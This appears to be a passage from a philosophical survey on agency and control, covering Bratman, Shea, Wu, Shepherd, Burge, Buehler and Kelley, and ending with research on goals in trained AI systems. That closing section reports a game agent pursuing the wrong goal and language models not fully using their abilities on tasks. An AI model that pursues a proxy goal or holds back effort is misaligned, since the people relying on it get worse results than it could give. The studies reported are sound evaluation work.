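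This seems right about the swindle. How Kolodny and Raz should respond is less obvious when the reasons are balanced. A traveller who intends to take the 9:40 but reserves a seat on the equally good 10:10 has not chosen a worse train, yet is plainly in a muddle. They can reply that the traveller has good reason to end up on one train or the other, and that such muddles tend to leave people on neither. But that reply again relies on what usually works out well.

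Other philosophers accept that rationality requires coherence but say that people may have no reason to comply. According to a review of his book *The Normativity of Rationality*, Benjamin Kiesewetter finds it unclear what such a requirement would be.

### Bratman on self-governance

Bratman wanted a reason for coherence that applies even when incoherence does no harm, and he found it in the value of governing one's own life. In outline, his argument runs as follows:

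1. People govern themselves on some matter only if their own standpoint guides what they think and do about it.
2. They have such a standpoint only if there is a clear answer to the question of where they stand. (The phrase is Frankfurt's.)
3. There is no clear answer if they intend an end but also intend something they believe is incompatible with it, or don't intend means they believe are necessary. Their plans seem both to include the end and to exclude it.
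4. So people who are incoherent in these ways are not governing themselves on that matter.
5. People have a reason to govern their own lives, provided that they are able to.
6. So they have a reason to avoid the incoherence.

In this argument, coherence is part of self-governance, not merely something that tends to promote it. On this view, the traveller whose sister cancelled had already fallen short of self-governance on Thursday night, because there was no fact about where they stood on the visit.

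The proviso in step 5 addresses a puzzle that Setiya raised. In it, a smoker can't give up his intention to smoke or his belief that smoking requires him to intend to buy a pack, so he can be coherent only by intending to buy one. If he ought to be coherent, it seems he ought to intend to buy cigarettes, which is hard to accept. Bratman replied that something like a compulsion has made the smoker unable to govern himself in this matter, so the usual reason for coherence doesn't apply to him.

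Brunero doubts step 3. In his example, he intends to propose changes to his department's graduate programme and believes that he must first send round a draft, but he gets distracted and never forms the intention to write it. He is furious with himself, because the changes matter to him and fit everything else he values. He is incoherent, but he clearly stands in favour of the changes.

His other objection concerns people who are torn. Sally would find a career in philosophy fulfilling, but a job in Silicon Valley would let her give far more to charity. She may have no clear stand on which career to pursue, and if Bratman's argument is right, she seems to have a weighty reason to take a stand, even though she is responding sensibly to good reasons on both sides. Bratman could reply that the norms apply to people who have formed an intention, and Sally hasn't yet. That is true, but in his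 argument the reason for coherence is a reason to have a clear stand, and Sally doesn't have one either.

Brunero thinks the argument might survive if self-governance also required people to put their stand into effect. This requirement would deal with the case of the unwritten draft. It would also bring self-governance much closer to control, since nothing in that case would get the draft written.

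Millgram asks whether people care about self-governance as much as Bratman supposes, since they have children, take jobs with unpredictable bosses and dream of being swept away by passion. A battalion commander who follows orders may not be governing himself at all, but if he intends to take a bridge and makes no arrangements to get there, he seems irrational in just the way anyone else would be. This is a good objection, although Bratman could say that the commander governs himself in deciding how to carry out his orders.

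### Coherence over time

Stability is harder to derive from self-governance than the other norms. In *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time*, Bratman (2017) takes an example from Jean-Paul Sartre, in which a young man must stay with his mother or join the Free French. He can't rank the two options, and decides to stay. Later he reconsiders and decides to fight, although nothing has changed. Each decision expresses something he values, so he seems to govern himself both times.

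Bratman thinks the young man still falls short of governing himself over time. When people act together, their intentions refer to one another's and their plans fit together. A person who carries out a plan has similar links between earlier and later intentions, and in a sense acts "together" with themselves. The young man breaks these links when he switches.

Bratman adds that planning agents who govern themselves over time have such self-governance as one of their ends. This end can support keeping to a decision made in the morning to drink only one glass at a party, even when the person now thinks that more would be better. But it doesn't support keeping to every earlier decision. In a puzzle of Gregory Kavka's, a person gets a large reward for deciding to drink a disgusting toxin later, and receives the reward before the time comes to drink it. Bratman distinguishes the two cases by what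 the person would regret afterwards, which is giving in at the party but going through with the plan to drink the toxin.

Tenenbaum (2021), in *On self-governance over time*, grants Bratman's argument about coherence at a single time, but doubts that any notion of self-governance over time can support a similar argument. The young man in Sartre's example always has a place where he stands, so steps 2 and 3 of the argument don't apply to him. His only failing is that his stand today differs from yesterday's, and it is hard to see why that should trouble him unless he already values being steady. Keeping to an earlier decision can even look like a loss of self-governance. Nefsky and Tenenbaum, in *Extended Agency and the Problem of Diachronic Autonomy*, describe someone who decides at breakfast to have a burrito for lunch and orders one at noon. If this person is simply abiding by the decision,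 the earlier self seems to be governing the later one.

In *Synchronic Plan Rationality*, Shemmer (2025) doubts the part that Tenenbaum grants, arguing that self-governance can't give people a reason to be consistent on every particular occasion, even at a single time. People still have general reasons to keep their plans consistent, and Shemmer thinks these are enough to support Bratman's larger claim that plans are central to how people deliberate. Brunero's unwritten draft supports a similar conclusion about means, since intending to write it wouldn't make it clearer where he stands. It would only make him more likely to get his changes through. But getting things done matters to any creature with goals, including the many that have no plans.

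### Shea's argument

In *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose*, Nicholas Shea (2025) argues that agents need coherence among their goals, and that some theories of agency overlook this. Shea focuses on AI, where people often take agency to be simply the capacity to pursue and achieve goals, but the argument also applies to animals.

According to some theories, such as Dennett's, an agent has a goal if supposing so makes good sense of its behaviour. A squirrel might have the goal of storing nuts, for example, but if it spent all day carrying the same nut into a hole and out again, neither storing nuts nor removing them would make sense of its behaviour as a whole. On these theories, a creature can have goals only if its behaviour is fairly coherent. Biologists rely on a similar assumption when they treat an organism's traits as if a rational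 agent had chosen them.

Realists, by contrast, hold that goals are real representations inside the agent. On this view, one such state could send the squirrel into the hole while another sends it out. Each could have its own content and its own effect on behaviour, even if they worked badly together. Shea concludes that a realist account of agency must also include mechanisms that give an agent some unity of purpose. In his view, agency comes in degrees, and better mechanisms of this sort make something more of an agent.

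Shea, in *Representation and Agency*, describes a guest at a buffet who wants to eat a lot and to have his friends' respect. If he gives more weight to food at one moment and to respect at the next, he may end up hungry and embarrassed. He could be excellent at working out how to get whatever he wants most at the moment and still get very little of what he wants overall.

The need for such mechanisms grows with an agent's abilities. An animal with two goals and one way of pursuing each has a single combination to get right. With ten ways of pursuing each goal there are 100 combinations, and with a third such goal there are 1,000, any of which might involve one action interfering with another. An agent that can act now for next month's goals can also act now in ways that interfere with them. Shea accepts that more sophisticated ways of pursuing goals, such as planning, bring some coherence,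 but substantial incoherence is still normal in people.

### A heater, a mouse and a traveller

A thermostat has only one goal, so it has no competing goals to reconcile. But a device with one goal can still undo its own work, as the controller in the earlier numerical example did when its correction factor k was 2.5. Bringing k below 2 fixes this without a separate mechanism for coherence.

If a room has an air conditioner set to 18 degrees and a heater set to 20, both machines run between those temperatures. If they are equally powerful, the room may stay at 19 indefinitely, although each machine is working perfectly. It would be hard to tell the system's goal from the temperature and the electricity bill alone, but anyone who opened the machines would find two definite settings. Shea describes this difference between inferring a system's goals from its behaviour and looking for them inside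 it. A switch that turns off the air conditioner while the heater is running would keep the room close to 20, but the room would then not reach the air conditioner's setting of 18.

An animal can't simply give up one of its goals. Suppose a mouse is hiding 10 metres from some seeds. Its hunger has a constant strength of 6, while its fear starts at 0 and rises by 1 with every metre from cover. The mouse always acts on whichever is stronger. At 5 metres hunger drives it on, and at 7 metres fear drives it back, so it hovers around 6 metres, in the open and without food. It would be better off either eating or staying hidden. A mechanism that dampened its fear once it had set out, unless a hawk appeared, would get it to the seeds. The mouse would then be trading food against safety in a fairly stable way, as Shea thinks agents need to, and it could do so without a plan.

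The traveller who intends both to take the 9:40 train and to attend a meeting at ten has a different remedy: they can notice the clash days ahead and cancel one of the two. If they don't notice, they can still prepare for the meeting, pack a bag and find the right platform. The conflict takes away their control over whether they do both things, but they still control what they do along the way.

### Which coherence does control require?

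Nobody would criticise the mouse for hovering in the open, or the heater for working against the air conditioner. We can criticise the traveller, because a person can recognise that their intentions conflict and revise them for that reason. Bratman and his critics disagree about this kind of coherence, which an agent can be at fault for lacking, while Shea's argument requires only the kind that a mechanism produces.

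Control requires even less coherence. A hovering mouse controls its steps, and goes around stones in its path, but doesn't control whether it gets fed. To control a result, an agent must not regularly undo the adjustments that serve it. A heater on its own meets this condition without any special mechanism. The mouse needs a mechanism to control its feeding, but not one that reconciles all its goals. Control can't require complete coherence, because humans control things even though none of them is completely coherent.

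A mouse that holds its course and gets the seeds has reached its goal by more than luck, yet it could not be criticised for failing. Control therefore does not require the kind of coherence that an agent can be criticised for lacking. If it did, the third reading would gain support, since the norms of coherence apply to creatures that can intend. Self-governance may well require an agent to be subject to norms, but that is a reason to distinguish it from control.

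The second reading is more plausible when people pursue something for a long time. A student who wants a law degree has to keep friends, money worries and other interests from crowding it out for several years, and people normally do this with a plan. It is hard to see how the student could control such a project without intending some goal that the project serves. But a plan is only one way to protect a goal from competing ones. Many salmon stop feeding when they enter fresh water, so they don't have to choose between getting home and finding food while swimming upstream.

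## 2009–2025: Theories of control

An animal that keeps undoing its own work can't control the result, but control must involve more than not undoing one's own work. Philosophers had relied on the idea of control for decades without defining it. Shepherd complained in *The Contours of Control* (2014) that theorists usually described some special kind, such as executive or conscious control, briefly on the way to a subject they thought more pressing. Several theories now try to define control itself, or the agency that goes with it. They disagree about whether control requires an intention, a simpler kind of aim, or no representation of a goal at all.

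### Controlled in one respect, automatic in another

Psychologists have found it hard to define the distinction between automatic and controlled processes. Wayne Wu's *On Automaticity and Control* illustrates it with someone looking for a friend in a crowd, who has to search if the friend is wearing grey but can't help noticing a neon pink jacket. In 1977 Walter Schneider and Richard Shiffrin defined an automatic process as one that needs no active control or attention from the subject, and a controlled process as one that runs under the subject's control, through attention. These definitions are nearly circular. Later psychologists resorted to listing typical differences between the two kinds of process. Wu's *Mental Action and the Threat of Automaticity* mentions one encyclopedia entry that lists 13 differences and another that lists seven.

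The distinction also leads to a puzzle. People practise a piano piece until their fingers play it automatically, and nobody thinks they lose control of it by mastering it. But if nothing automatic is under control, and to act is to exercise control, it seems to follow that hardly anyone ever acts, because automatic processes run through nearly everything people do. Galen Strawson had argued for something close to this about thinking. He compared imagining to throwing a dart, since a person can decide to picture a pink elephant but must then wait for the picture to arrive.

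Wu's solution is that no process is automatic or controlled as a whole. It is one or the other only in respect of a particular feature:

- A process is controlled in respect of a feature if and only if it has that feature because the agent intended it to.
- A process is automatic in respect of a feature if and only if it is not controlled in respect of that feature.

When someone reaches for a mug, the movement is controlled in that it is a reach for that mug, but its speed and the angle of each joint are automatic. Similarly, someone who imagines a pink elephant may picture it facing left without intending to. The elephant is pink because the person meant it to be, and that is enough to make the imagining an action.

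The definition removes the puzzle and fits the idea that people control an event under some descriptions and not others. Under this definition, people control only what they intend, so the first reading is true. This requirement is less demanding than it sounds, because Wu, in *Experts and Deviants* (2016), uses "intention" for any state that represents an action and has the role of producing it, including Davidson's pairs of beliefs and desires.

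Causation by an intention is not enough for control, however. If Davidson's climber decides to drop his companion and his hands then go limp from horror, he lets go because he intended to, but he does not control the movement. Wu therefore requires the intention to produce the action by directing attention. People can usually act on many things and do many things with each, and an intention favours one pairing. In an example from Roderick Chisholm, a nephew sets out to murder his uncle, drives too fast in his agitation, and runs over a pedestrian who happens to be the uncle. His intention caused the death, but it did not direct his attention to the man in the road so as to guide his steering. Likewise, the climber's intention does not direct his attention to his hands, and he does not use information about their position to let go.

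*The Shape of Agency* (Shepherd 2021) objects that Wu requires an *appropriate* link through attention, and that attention can go wrong just as intention can. Suppose the nephew's murderous intention made him so jumpy that bright colours kept catching his eye, and he steered into his uncle's orange coat. The intention would have directed his attention to the right man, but not in a way that gave him control. Wu has probably identified something that usually goes wrong in these cases, but he hasn't explained what going wrong is, because he doesn't say what makes a link appropriate.

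### How many kinds of control?

In the discussion under Wu's post, Shepherd raised skilled behaviour, which seems highly controlled partly *because* so much of it is automatic. Wu replied with a piano teacher's remark that one practises to be able to play as one wants. On this view, skill combines automaticity and control, since the pianist plays the notes automatically and is free to control the nuances. Wayne Christensen wasn't fully satisfied. He pointed out that an elite pianist has far more control over a performance than a beginner, and that even the details nobody specifies turn out much as the pianist wants.

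Fridland held that Wu's kind of control is only the top of four levels in a skilled action. She called the lower levels control too because they respond suitably to changing circumstances, though she admitted that she couldn't think of a better word. Wu came to agree that "control" has many meanings, and offered "agentive control" as a name for his own notion.

Wu's fencer example challenges his definition more than the pianist example does. An expert fencer is in a toy shop when her niece picks up a toy sword and lunges, and the fencer parries without intending to. Wu accepts that the parry is skilled and intelligent, because years of deliberate practice set up the response. Yet no present intention gives the parry any of its features, so on his definition it is automatic in every respect. If the fencer controls her arm here, as she certainly seems to, the first reading is false of at least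 one kind of control. The second reading is also doubtful, unless she has some standing intention that the parry serves.

A reader of the post asked about a cat chasing a laser pointer. Wu ties intentions to a capacity for practical reasoning, which would probably exclude the cat, but suggested that one could relax the definition of control to require representations of goals instead of intentions. Many more animals would then have control. The relaxed definition no longer supports the third reading, because a creature could represent a goal without being able to intend anything.

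### Doing it again

Shepherd judges control by asking whether someone could repeat a success. In his example, Frankie is such a poor batter that he often misses a ball resting on a stand. He shuts his eyes, intends to hit a home run, swings, and hits one. His intention caused exactly what he intended, but only by luck. We can estimate how much luck was involved by imagining the same intention with the ball a little faster or higher, or Frankie's arms a little more tired, and asking how often he would succeed.

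Shepherd therefore defines the degree of an agent's control over carrying out a plan as the rate at which their behaviour matches it, across a well-chosen set of circumstances in which they have that plan and it helps to cause what they do. The match can be partial. If Bill intends to hit the bullseye with each of 100 darts, 11 may hit it, 46 may land within an inch of it, and 82 may land within five inches. Each figure measures his control at a different level of precision.

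In 2014 Shepherd allowed the plan to come from any suitable motivating state, with intentions as the main example. In his 2021 book he calls such states "plan-states" and includes urges and motor representations. A plan-state must represent something as to be done, and its content must help explain why the agent moves towards doing it. It must also be a state of the agent and not merely of some part, such as the early visual system. An intention in Bratman's sense meets these conditions, but so do states that do not settle in advance what the agent will do.

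The choice of circumstances matters a great deal. Suppose two basketball players, Ana and Ben, take many free throws in a quiet gym and in a noisy arena.

| | Quiet gym | Noisy arena | Half in each | A quarter in the gym, the rest in the arena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana scores | 90% | 60% | 75% | 67.5% |
| Ben scores | 70% | 68% | 69% | 68.5% |

Ana has more control in the gym and Ben has more in the arena. Who has more control overall depends on how we weight the two settings, and nothing about Ana or Ben determines the right weights. Shepherd accepts this and would keep the rates separate, because averaging them hides the fact that noise bothers Ana but not Ben. He also thinks everyday claims about who has more control are often too vague to settle.

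The success rates for each setting are as objective as any other statistics, even if one might worry that control has become a matter of our interests. These rates measure Ana's control, which Shepherd identifies with whatever about her body and mind explains her scores.

### Shepherd's answer to deviance

Shepherd's account also offers an answer to deviant causation. On this account, an agent exercises control on a particular occasion only if the degree of success is within the agent's normal range in similar circumstances, and comes about by a causal route that leads to such success often enough. If a golfer's ball bounces off a tree on to the fairway, the success may be within the normal range, since the golfer often hits the fairway. But the shot fails the second condition, because hitting trees is not a reliable way of getting there. Similarly, being overcome with horror is not a reliable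 way of carrying out a plan to let go of a rope.

Shepherd considers a climber whose grip is so loose that he would drop the rope whatever he did. Shepherd argues that if the climber planned to let go in a particular way, he may still have failed to do what he planned. But this argument doesn't work for very simple plans. For example, an angel balanced on the head of a pin might intend only to make itself fall. Its intentions produce completely random movements, but any movement will make it fall. Shepherd accepts that the angel's fall is not deviant, since some plans are easy to carry out.

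That is tolerable for the angel but harder to accept for a nervous climber. Suppose that whenever he decides to let go of something that matters, horror loosens his hands before he can open them. His decisions then always lead to dropping, yet he seems as much a victim of his nerves as before. Shepherd could add circumstances with stickier ropes, which limp hands would fail to release. This seems the right reply, but the verdict then depends on which ropes we include, and the reply brings back the sensitivity that Peacocke and Bishop required.

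Luck also affects controlled behaviour. Suppose a player who makes half of his free throws hits one and misses the next, and the only difference is random noise. Shepherd holds that the player exercised the same degree of control both times. This seems right, and it means that we can infer little from a single result about how much control someone had.

### Agency without aims

Tyler Burge's "Primitive Agency and Natural Norms" (2009) begins with much simpler organisms, such as paramecia, single-celled creatures that swim by beating the tiny hairs on their surface. A paramecium has no plan-states, and Burge thinks it represents nothing at all, but he counts some of its behaviour as its own because the whole organism coordinates it. Kelley explains in *A Control Theory of Action* that, for Burge, the difference between what such a creature does and what merely happens to it depends on a standard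 that comes from its biological needs. Burge contrasts this with a more advanced kind of agency, in which the agent "does not act blindly" but pursues goals that it represents.

Burge was explaining agency, not control, but the two are hard to separate here. If a paramecium controls its swimming, then all three readings are false, and so is Shepherd's requirement of a plan-state. A critic could accept that the paramecium governs its goal-directed behaviour but say that control requires more. Platelets, after all, also meet biological standards when they start a clot. Burge can answer that a paramecium, unlike a platelet, is a whole organism. Whether this matters depends on what we think the word "agent" adds.

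### Attention and the executive system

People can change how much control they have over an action while performing it. In *Flexible Occurrent Control*, Denis Buehler describes a pianist playing a György Ligeti étude who concentrates on a repeated figure in the left hand, or starts counting beats when the rhythm becomes irregular. A man walking home from the metro sees a cyclist coming at him and glances back and forth between the bicycle and the pavement ahead, which gives his motor system the precise information it needs to time a sidestep.

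Buehler points out that control can increase in two ways. The agent may become more likely to succeed, or may determine more of the action's details, as when a pianist decides to stress a particular note. This helps explain why Wu and Shepherd seemed to disagree about skill. A beginning violinist trying to play middle C intends the finger placement, the bow angle and the position of the feet, while an expert intends only the note. If all goes well, the beginner controls more details in Wu's sense, but the expert has more control in Shepherd's sense because she is far more likely to produce a good middle C.

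Buehler argues that attention is neither necessary nor sufficient for control, since people manage to walk down the street while reading a newspaper. He also claims that a person's guidance of their attention consists in its control by the executive system, the set of capacities with which people keep information in mind, switch between tasks and hold back responses. On this view, the walker directs his attention when his executive system moves it from the pavement to a bicycle, but not when a sudden bang draws it.

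Frankfurt had said that in an action the working of the adjusting mechanism *is* the agent's guidance, but he didn't say which mechanisms qualify. Buehler names one that psychologists can study. An animal might have such a mechanism without being able to make plans, so his proposal doesn't support the third reading.

### Kelley's three conditions

Mikayla Kelley defines action as movement that the mover controls. Her definition of control is general enough to cover moving one's own leg, steering a car and making a dog bark. Someone or something controls a movement under a description if and only if it meets three conditions:

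1. **Aim.** During the movement, the controller aims at its fitting that description.
2. **Modal support.** The success is not a fluke. It would have survived small changes in the circumstances, or the movement would have changed to match small changes in the aim.
3. **Explanation.** The aim helps to explain this non-accidental success. The rest of the explanation lies mostly in the controller's own body and mind, or in something outside that the controller is using as a means.

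For Kelley, aiming at something means representing it favourably or as something to be brought about. The representation must also belong to the controller. Intentions are aims, but so are the belief and desire behind an action, judgements that something is good, and the motor representations that skilled movement relies on. Aims need not be conscious, and a controller can have them without language. Kelley's condition replaces "intention" with "aim" in the first reading, so that to control a thing, one must aim at that very thing.

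The second condition allows two sorts of control. One basketball player makes the same free throw whether she is tired or fresh, indoors or out. Another can drop the ball straight in, bounce it off the backboard or bounce it off the front of the rim, as she chooses, but only in very particular circumstances. Both players control their shots. Neither sort of control requires feedback during the movement, so a frog can control the flick of its tongue at a fly even if it can't correct the flick once it has begun.

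Digestion shows why a third condition is necessary. Suppose a woman feels her stomach gurgling after lunch and forms the aim of digesting her food. She aims at it, and it happens reliably, but it would have happened anyway. Her aim explains nothing, so she doesn't control it. (If she ate the lunch *in order* to digest it, Kelley thinks that her digesting might count as an action, though she still wouldn't control the individual contractions of her stomach.)

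In another case, a patient intends to kick. The doctor, who can read minds, wants to help and taps the patient's knee with a hammer. The doctor is skilful enough to have produced the kick in many other circumstances. The patient's aim helps to explain the kick this time, because the doctor was responding to it, but the doctor explains most of it. If the patient had known about the doctor's powers and used them, both would have controlled the kick. This answers Peacocke's neurophysiologist case better than sensitivity alone could, because it explains why a second person sometimes takes control away and sometimes doesn't.

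A nerve implant is a harder case if the patient doesn't know about it. He then can't use it as a means, but he surely moves his own leg. Kelley could count the implant as part of the patient's body, but much would then depend on where the body ends.

The climber is a problem for the third condition, because everything between his intention and his limp hands happens inside him. Kelley could require the explanation to involve "the right sort" of facts about his body and mind, but that would leave deviance unexplained. She prefers to accept that he has slight control over dropping his companion, though perhaps too little for it to be an action. He intended to drop him, and in many similar situations the same attack of nerves would have had the same result.

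This is a real problem. The effect of his horror would survive a change in the circumstances, but he isn't doing anything with his horror. Shepherd has the better answer here, even if it depends on the choice of ropes. Kelley's view of degrees of control in general is more attractive, since a sharp line between having control and having none would be surprising.

Kelley's treatment of side effects is also hard to accept. She counts a foreseen but unintended effect as an aim, so the Strategic Bomber's killing of the children is an action of his under that description. She argues that he sees the deaths as something to be brought about, but he only expects them. She could drop the claim that foreseen side effects are aims without changing her three conditions.

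### Four cases compared

The table applies the theories to four cases. Some entries, including all those about the spider, follow from the definitions and are not the philosophers' own verdicts.

| | Spider crossing a table | Pianist's finger in a piece she knows well | Climber | Heating system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu | No, if intending takes practical reasoning; perhaps, if representing a goal is enough | Automatic in its details, though she controls her playing of the piece | No control: his intention doesn't guide the movement through attention | No agentive control |
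| Shepherd | Yes, if a plan-state of its own reliably moves its legs | Yes, if a plan-state of hers covers the movement | No control, unless the route is reliable | Control in an engineer's sense, but not an agent's |
| Burge | Yes, whether or not it represents a goal | Yes, as part of what the whole person is doing | No: the limpness isn't coordinated behaviour | No: it has no biological needs |
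| Buehler | Yes, if it can guide its movements as an individual | Yes, and she can increase her control by attending | No guidance while his hands go limp | No: it has no attention to guide |
| Kelley | Yes, if it has an aim of its own | Yes, even under the most detailed description | Slight control | Unclear |

None of the accounts in the table requires an intention in Bratman's sense. Wu's strict version comes closest, since it requires the kind of state that practical reasoning can produce.

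### Is the disagreement about a word?

Wu and Kelley seem to disagree about how to describe the pianist's finger movements, rather than about any fact. Wu calls the details automatic and Kelley calls them controlled, but both can say that the pianist intends to play the piece, that she doesn't consciously intend each movement, and that her motor system suits each movement to the music. Fridland made a similar point in her exchange with Wu. She thought that she and Wu disagreed about whether to *call* the lower levels control, but not about whether those levels were intelligent. She added that calling them control might encourage philosophers to take them seriously.

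So part of the dispute is about what "control" means, and this matters most for the first reading. Wu's definition would make that reading true, but only of control in Wu's sense. It wouldn't show that a typist lacks Shepherd's kind of control over the keys, or that this kind is less important.

Kelley thinks the various kinds of control are forms of one thing, as red and blue are forms of colour, and that theorists go wrong when they mistake one form for the whole. On this view, Davidson, Bratman and Frankfurt each described a real kind of control. That would end the argument, but it is a substantial claim and might be false. Wu raised the possibility that the things cognitive scientists call control have no interesting property in common. If so, "does control require intention?" is several questions, and the answer to one is no guide to the others.

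Other disagreements are factual and would remain even if the vocabulary changed. One is whether anything in a spider represents the far side of the table. Another is whether the climber's limp hands on the mountain were at all like a deliberate release, which affects how we should judge him. The third reading is also about more than words. Someone could reserve "control" for creatures that can intend, but if the spider has an aim of its own and reaches it by more than luck, it still has much of what a person has when crossing a room.

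### Whose aim is it?

That last point assumes that the aim is the *spider's*, and none of these theories fully explains what makes an aim the agent's. Shepherd relies on an intuitive idea of which states are the agent's, and Kelley describes "belonging" as a placeholder for further work. Without the requirement that the state belong to the agent, their theories would imply that a person was controlling their pupils if some mechanism in the brainstem represented the right width for the pupils and widened them accordingly.

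Kelley suggests that an unconscious representation belongs to a person if it serves one of their conscious aims. This works well for the pianist, whose finger movements serve her intention to play the piece. It also brings back something like the second reading, since the finger is then under her control only because of something else she intends. But it can't explain how the conscious aim came to be hers, and it doesn't cover animals without conscious aims.

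Kelley also mentions integration. A man who sabotages a friendship without realising it may be acting on his own aim if the hidden motive is closely bound up with the rest of his mind. This could apply to spiders. If a spider's hunger, the sight of prey and the shadow of a bird can each change where it is heading, its course depends on the state of the whole animal, whereas the width of a pupil mostly does not. The foot that keeps time with a band falls in between, because it follows the music but has little to do with anything else the person wants. Kelley leaves such cases open, saying that whether drumming one's fingers is an action depends on the psychology behind it and on whose aim it serves.

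Integration comes in degrees, which may be right, but it isn't obviously limited to animals. A heating system might weigh the weather, the price of electricity and the household's habits against each other. Its setting would then be better integrated with its other states than the foot-tapper's rhythm is.

Buehler's executive system offers a more definite test, at least for attention. But the executive system is only part of a person, and one can ask why its work should count as the person's when the brainstem's doesn't. The natural answer is that it coordinates the other parts, but that appeals to integration again. The test also seems too strict for fast movements. When people redirected a finger to a dot that had jumped, the first corrections came before their instructions could make any difference, so the executive system can hardly have been directing the movement at that moment. Burge's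 requirement that the whole organism coordinate its behaviour avoids the problem of owning aims, because it doesn't mention aims. But a violent sneeze also involves much of the body, and someone who takes this approach has to explain why a person doesn't control sneezing.

A stricter test would be whether the agent endorses the aim. Kelley discusses an addict who buys a drug because of a desire he wishes he didn't have. She thinks he controls the purchase in one sense but lacks a more substantial kind of control because he doesn't endorse the desire. That seems right about the addict, but endorsement can't be the general test, since a spider can have control without endorsing anything.

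Kelley has two doubts about ordinary heating systems. Saying that they represent a temperature as something to be brought about may be only a manner of speaking, and even if they do, the aim may belong to whoever built them. The second doubt is hard to sustain once the builder is dead and the householder has forgotten the dial, because neither is now aiming at 20 degrees. Either the system itself then has the aim, or nothing does. For a simple thermostat, it is more plausible that nothing does, since its dial can give it a goal without anyone having an aim.

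## 2018–2026: Goals in trained AI systems

A thermostat's goal is set on its dial, and the planning programs of the 1980s had a store of adopted plans. Engineers now build most AI systems by training them. A learning procedure repeatedly adjusts a network's weights, the numbers inside it, so that its outputs score better on some task. Because engineers don't write a goal into the weights, they can't simply look it up there.

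In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained a program on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the program often ran past it to the end. Before this change, Wright's test couldn't have shown whether the program's goal was the coin or the end of the level, because running right had tended to achieve both.

One can infer such a system's goal from its behaviour, as Dennett would, or look inside it for states that represent the goal.

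### Scoring a goal by its predictions

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) quantified Dennett's idea in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*. Their measure, maximum-entropy goal-directedness, is how much better a proposed goal predicts a system's choices than chance does.

An agent can pursue a goal badly, so the method doesn't assume perfect choices. For each level of success the agent might have, it makes a prediction that assumes that level of success and is otherwise as random as possible. ("Maximum entropy" means as random as the assumptions allow.) It then keeps whichever prediction fits the actual choices best. For a single decision,

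score = average of ln(probability the best prediction gave to the actual choice) − ln(1 / number of options)

For a series of decisions, one adds up the scores.

In one example, a mouse has cheese either to its left or to its right. Chance gives each direction a probability of one half, and ln(1/2) is about −0.69. If the mouse always goes towards the cheese, the best prediction gives that choice a probability of 1. Since ln 1 is 0, the score is 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69, or ln 2, the highest possible with two options.

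If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction is 80%. Its average log probability is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50, so the score is −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19. A prediction of 90% would do worse, with an average of −0.54, because it is badly wrong whenever the mouse turns away. A mouse that chooses at random scores 0. One that always runs away from the cheese scores 0.69, because the measure counts consistent avoidance as much as consistent pursuit.

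A thermostat can do very well on this test. Suppose the room is too cold or too warm at each reading, and only one heating setting, on or off, brings it closer to 20 degrees. A working thermostat always chooses that setting, so it scores 0.69 per reading, or about 69 over a hundred readings. A person who works the switch by hand and gets it right 80% of the time scores about 19 over the same hundred readings.

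The ball in the bowl also scores well on the measure, because it always rolls toward the bottom, and the goal of reaching the bottom therefore predicts its direction perfectly. But the measure compares the goal only with chance, even though gravity predicts the ball's movements just as well. As MacDermott and colleagues describe it, a 2018 proposal by Laurent Orseau and colleagues compares the hypothesis that the system is an agent with a goal with the hypothesis that it is "just a device". This seems closer to Dennett's view that attributing goals is useful mainly where simpler explanations become unmanageable.

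The score also depends on which results one considers. Any system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets a perfect score for the goal of doing that. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think it would be uninformative to score a language model for the goal of producing the text it produces. They also proved that if an agent can affect a result only through some intermediate state, it scores at least as high for the intermediate state as for the result. For example, an agent that can affect next week only through tomorrow scores at least as high for tomorrow as for next week. We therefore can't tell from the score whether a system pursues something for its own sake or as a means, and the second reading depends on that distinction.

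### Ability and effort

A system might also fail at a task because it lacks the ability, or because it doesn't use the ability it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two by measuring how fully a model uses its abilities:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

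Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Choosing blocks at random gives an average height of 15 centimetres. Given how well the model can measure blocks, it should average 18, but it averages 17. Its goal-directedness is 2/3, because it gains two of the three centimetres it could have gained over random choice. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if it does as well as its measuring allows.

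The researchers tested eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in a simulated world with three to five blocks, each 5 to 10 centimetres high. Every measurement had a random error, typically about a tenth of the block's height, and the models had been told that they could measure again. In other tasks they had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, sometimes while the program changed a fifth of their actions at random. The researchers estimated each model's abilities by testing each ability separately, for instance by asking the model only to find the height of one block.

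Most models didn't make full use of their abilities. All of them measured each block significantly fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built a poor pair of towers without taking any more. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped, but didn't make it fully goal-directed.

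These models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones, but the distinction is still useful. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained models to keep their answers short, a goal that would compete with careful measurement much as saving energy competes with an animal's other goals. A low score might therefore reflect a second goal rather than weak pursuit of the assigned one. A high score doesn't require a mind, since a thermostat that always does as well as its abilities allow would score 1.

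### Looking for the goal inside

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), Arghal, Chen and colleagues tested a language model's behaviour and examined its internal representations. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model whose weights are public, a text map of a grid and asked it to move one square at a time to a goal square.

The model made the best available move 97.3% of the time on the smallest grids, 7 squares by 7, and 78.7% of the time on the largest, 15 by 15. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key and reached the goal. But when the researchers removed the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its mistaken moves took it towards the key. The researchers suspect that the model had learned to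 associate keys with progress in games.

The researchers trained probes, small separate networks that predict the contents of each square from the model's internal activity. The best probe was right about roughly 70% of squares. It usually placed the model and the goal near their true positions, with an average error of less than two squares.

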